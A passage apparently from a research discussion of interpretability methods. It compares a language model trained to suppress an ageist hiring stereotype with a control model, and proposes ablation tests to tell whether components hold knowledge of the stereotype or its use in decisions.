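Components are hard to match between the models because two models pretrained separately can do the same job with different components. The control might therefore seem to use other components merely because its own are arranged differently. One solution is to start both models from the same partly trained model, before it has been trained on any ageist remarks, and include those remarks in only one model's further training. Another is to match components by the texts that activate them.

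Even if the match is perfect, a component may hold knowledge of the attitude rather than the attitude itself. The control model should also have components for the stereotype. Retraining could connect these components to hiring decisions in both models, in which case the original components would return to their old role through relearning.

The researcher can test this by switching the components off and asking the model what people commonly say about older workers. If the model can no longer answer, the components hold at least some of the knowledge. If it answers well but now chooses evenly between applicants, the components have more to do with using the stereotype than with knowing it.

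Examining the real models is most informative before any retraining, when the researcher could try the toy model's test of removing the mask. If something is blocking a working connection from the stereotype to the suppressed model's decisions, removing the block should bring back the bias in that model but not in the control.

The test assumes that the model's knowledge of a stereotype is at least partly separate from its use of the stereotype. If both depend on the same weights, no component will correspond to the attitude alone, and the researcher will have to rely on comparing how the two models behave.
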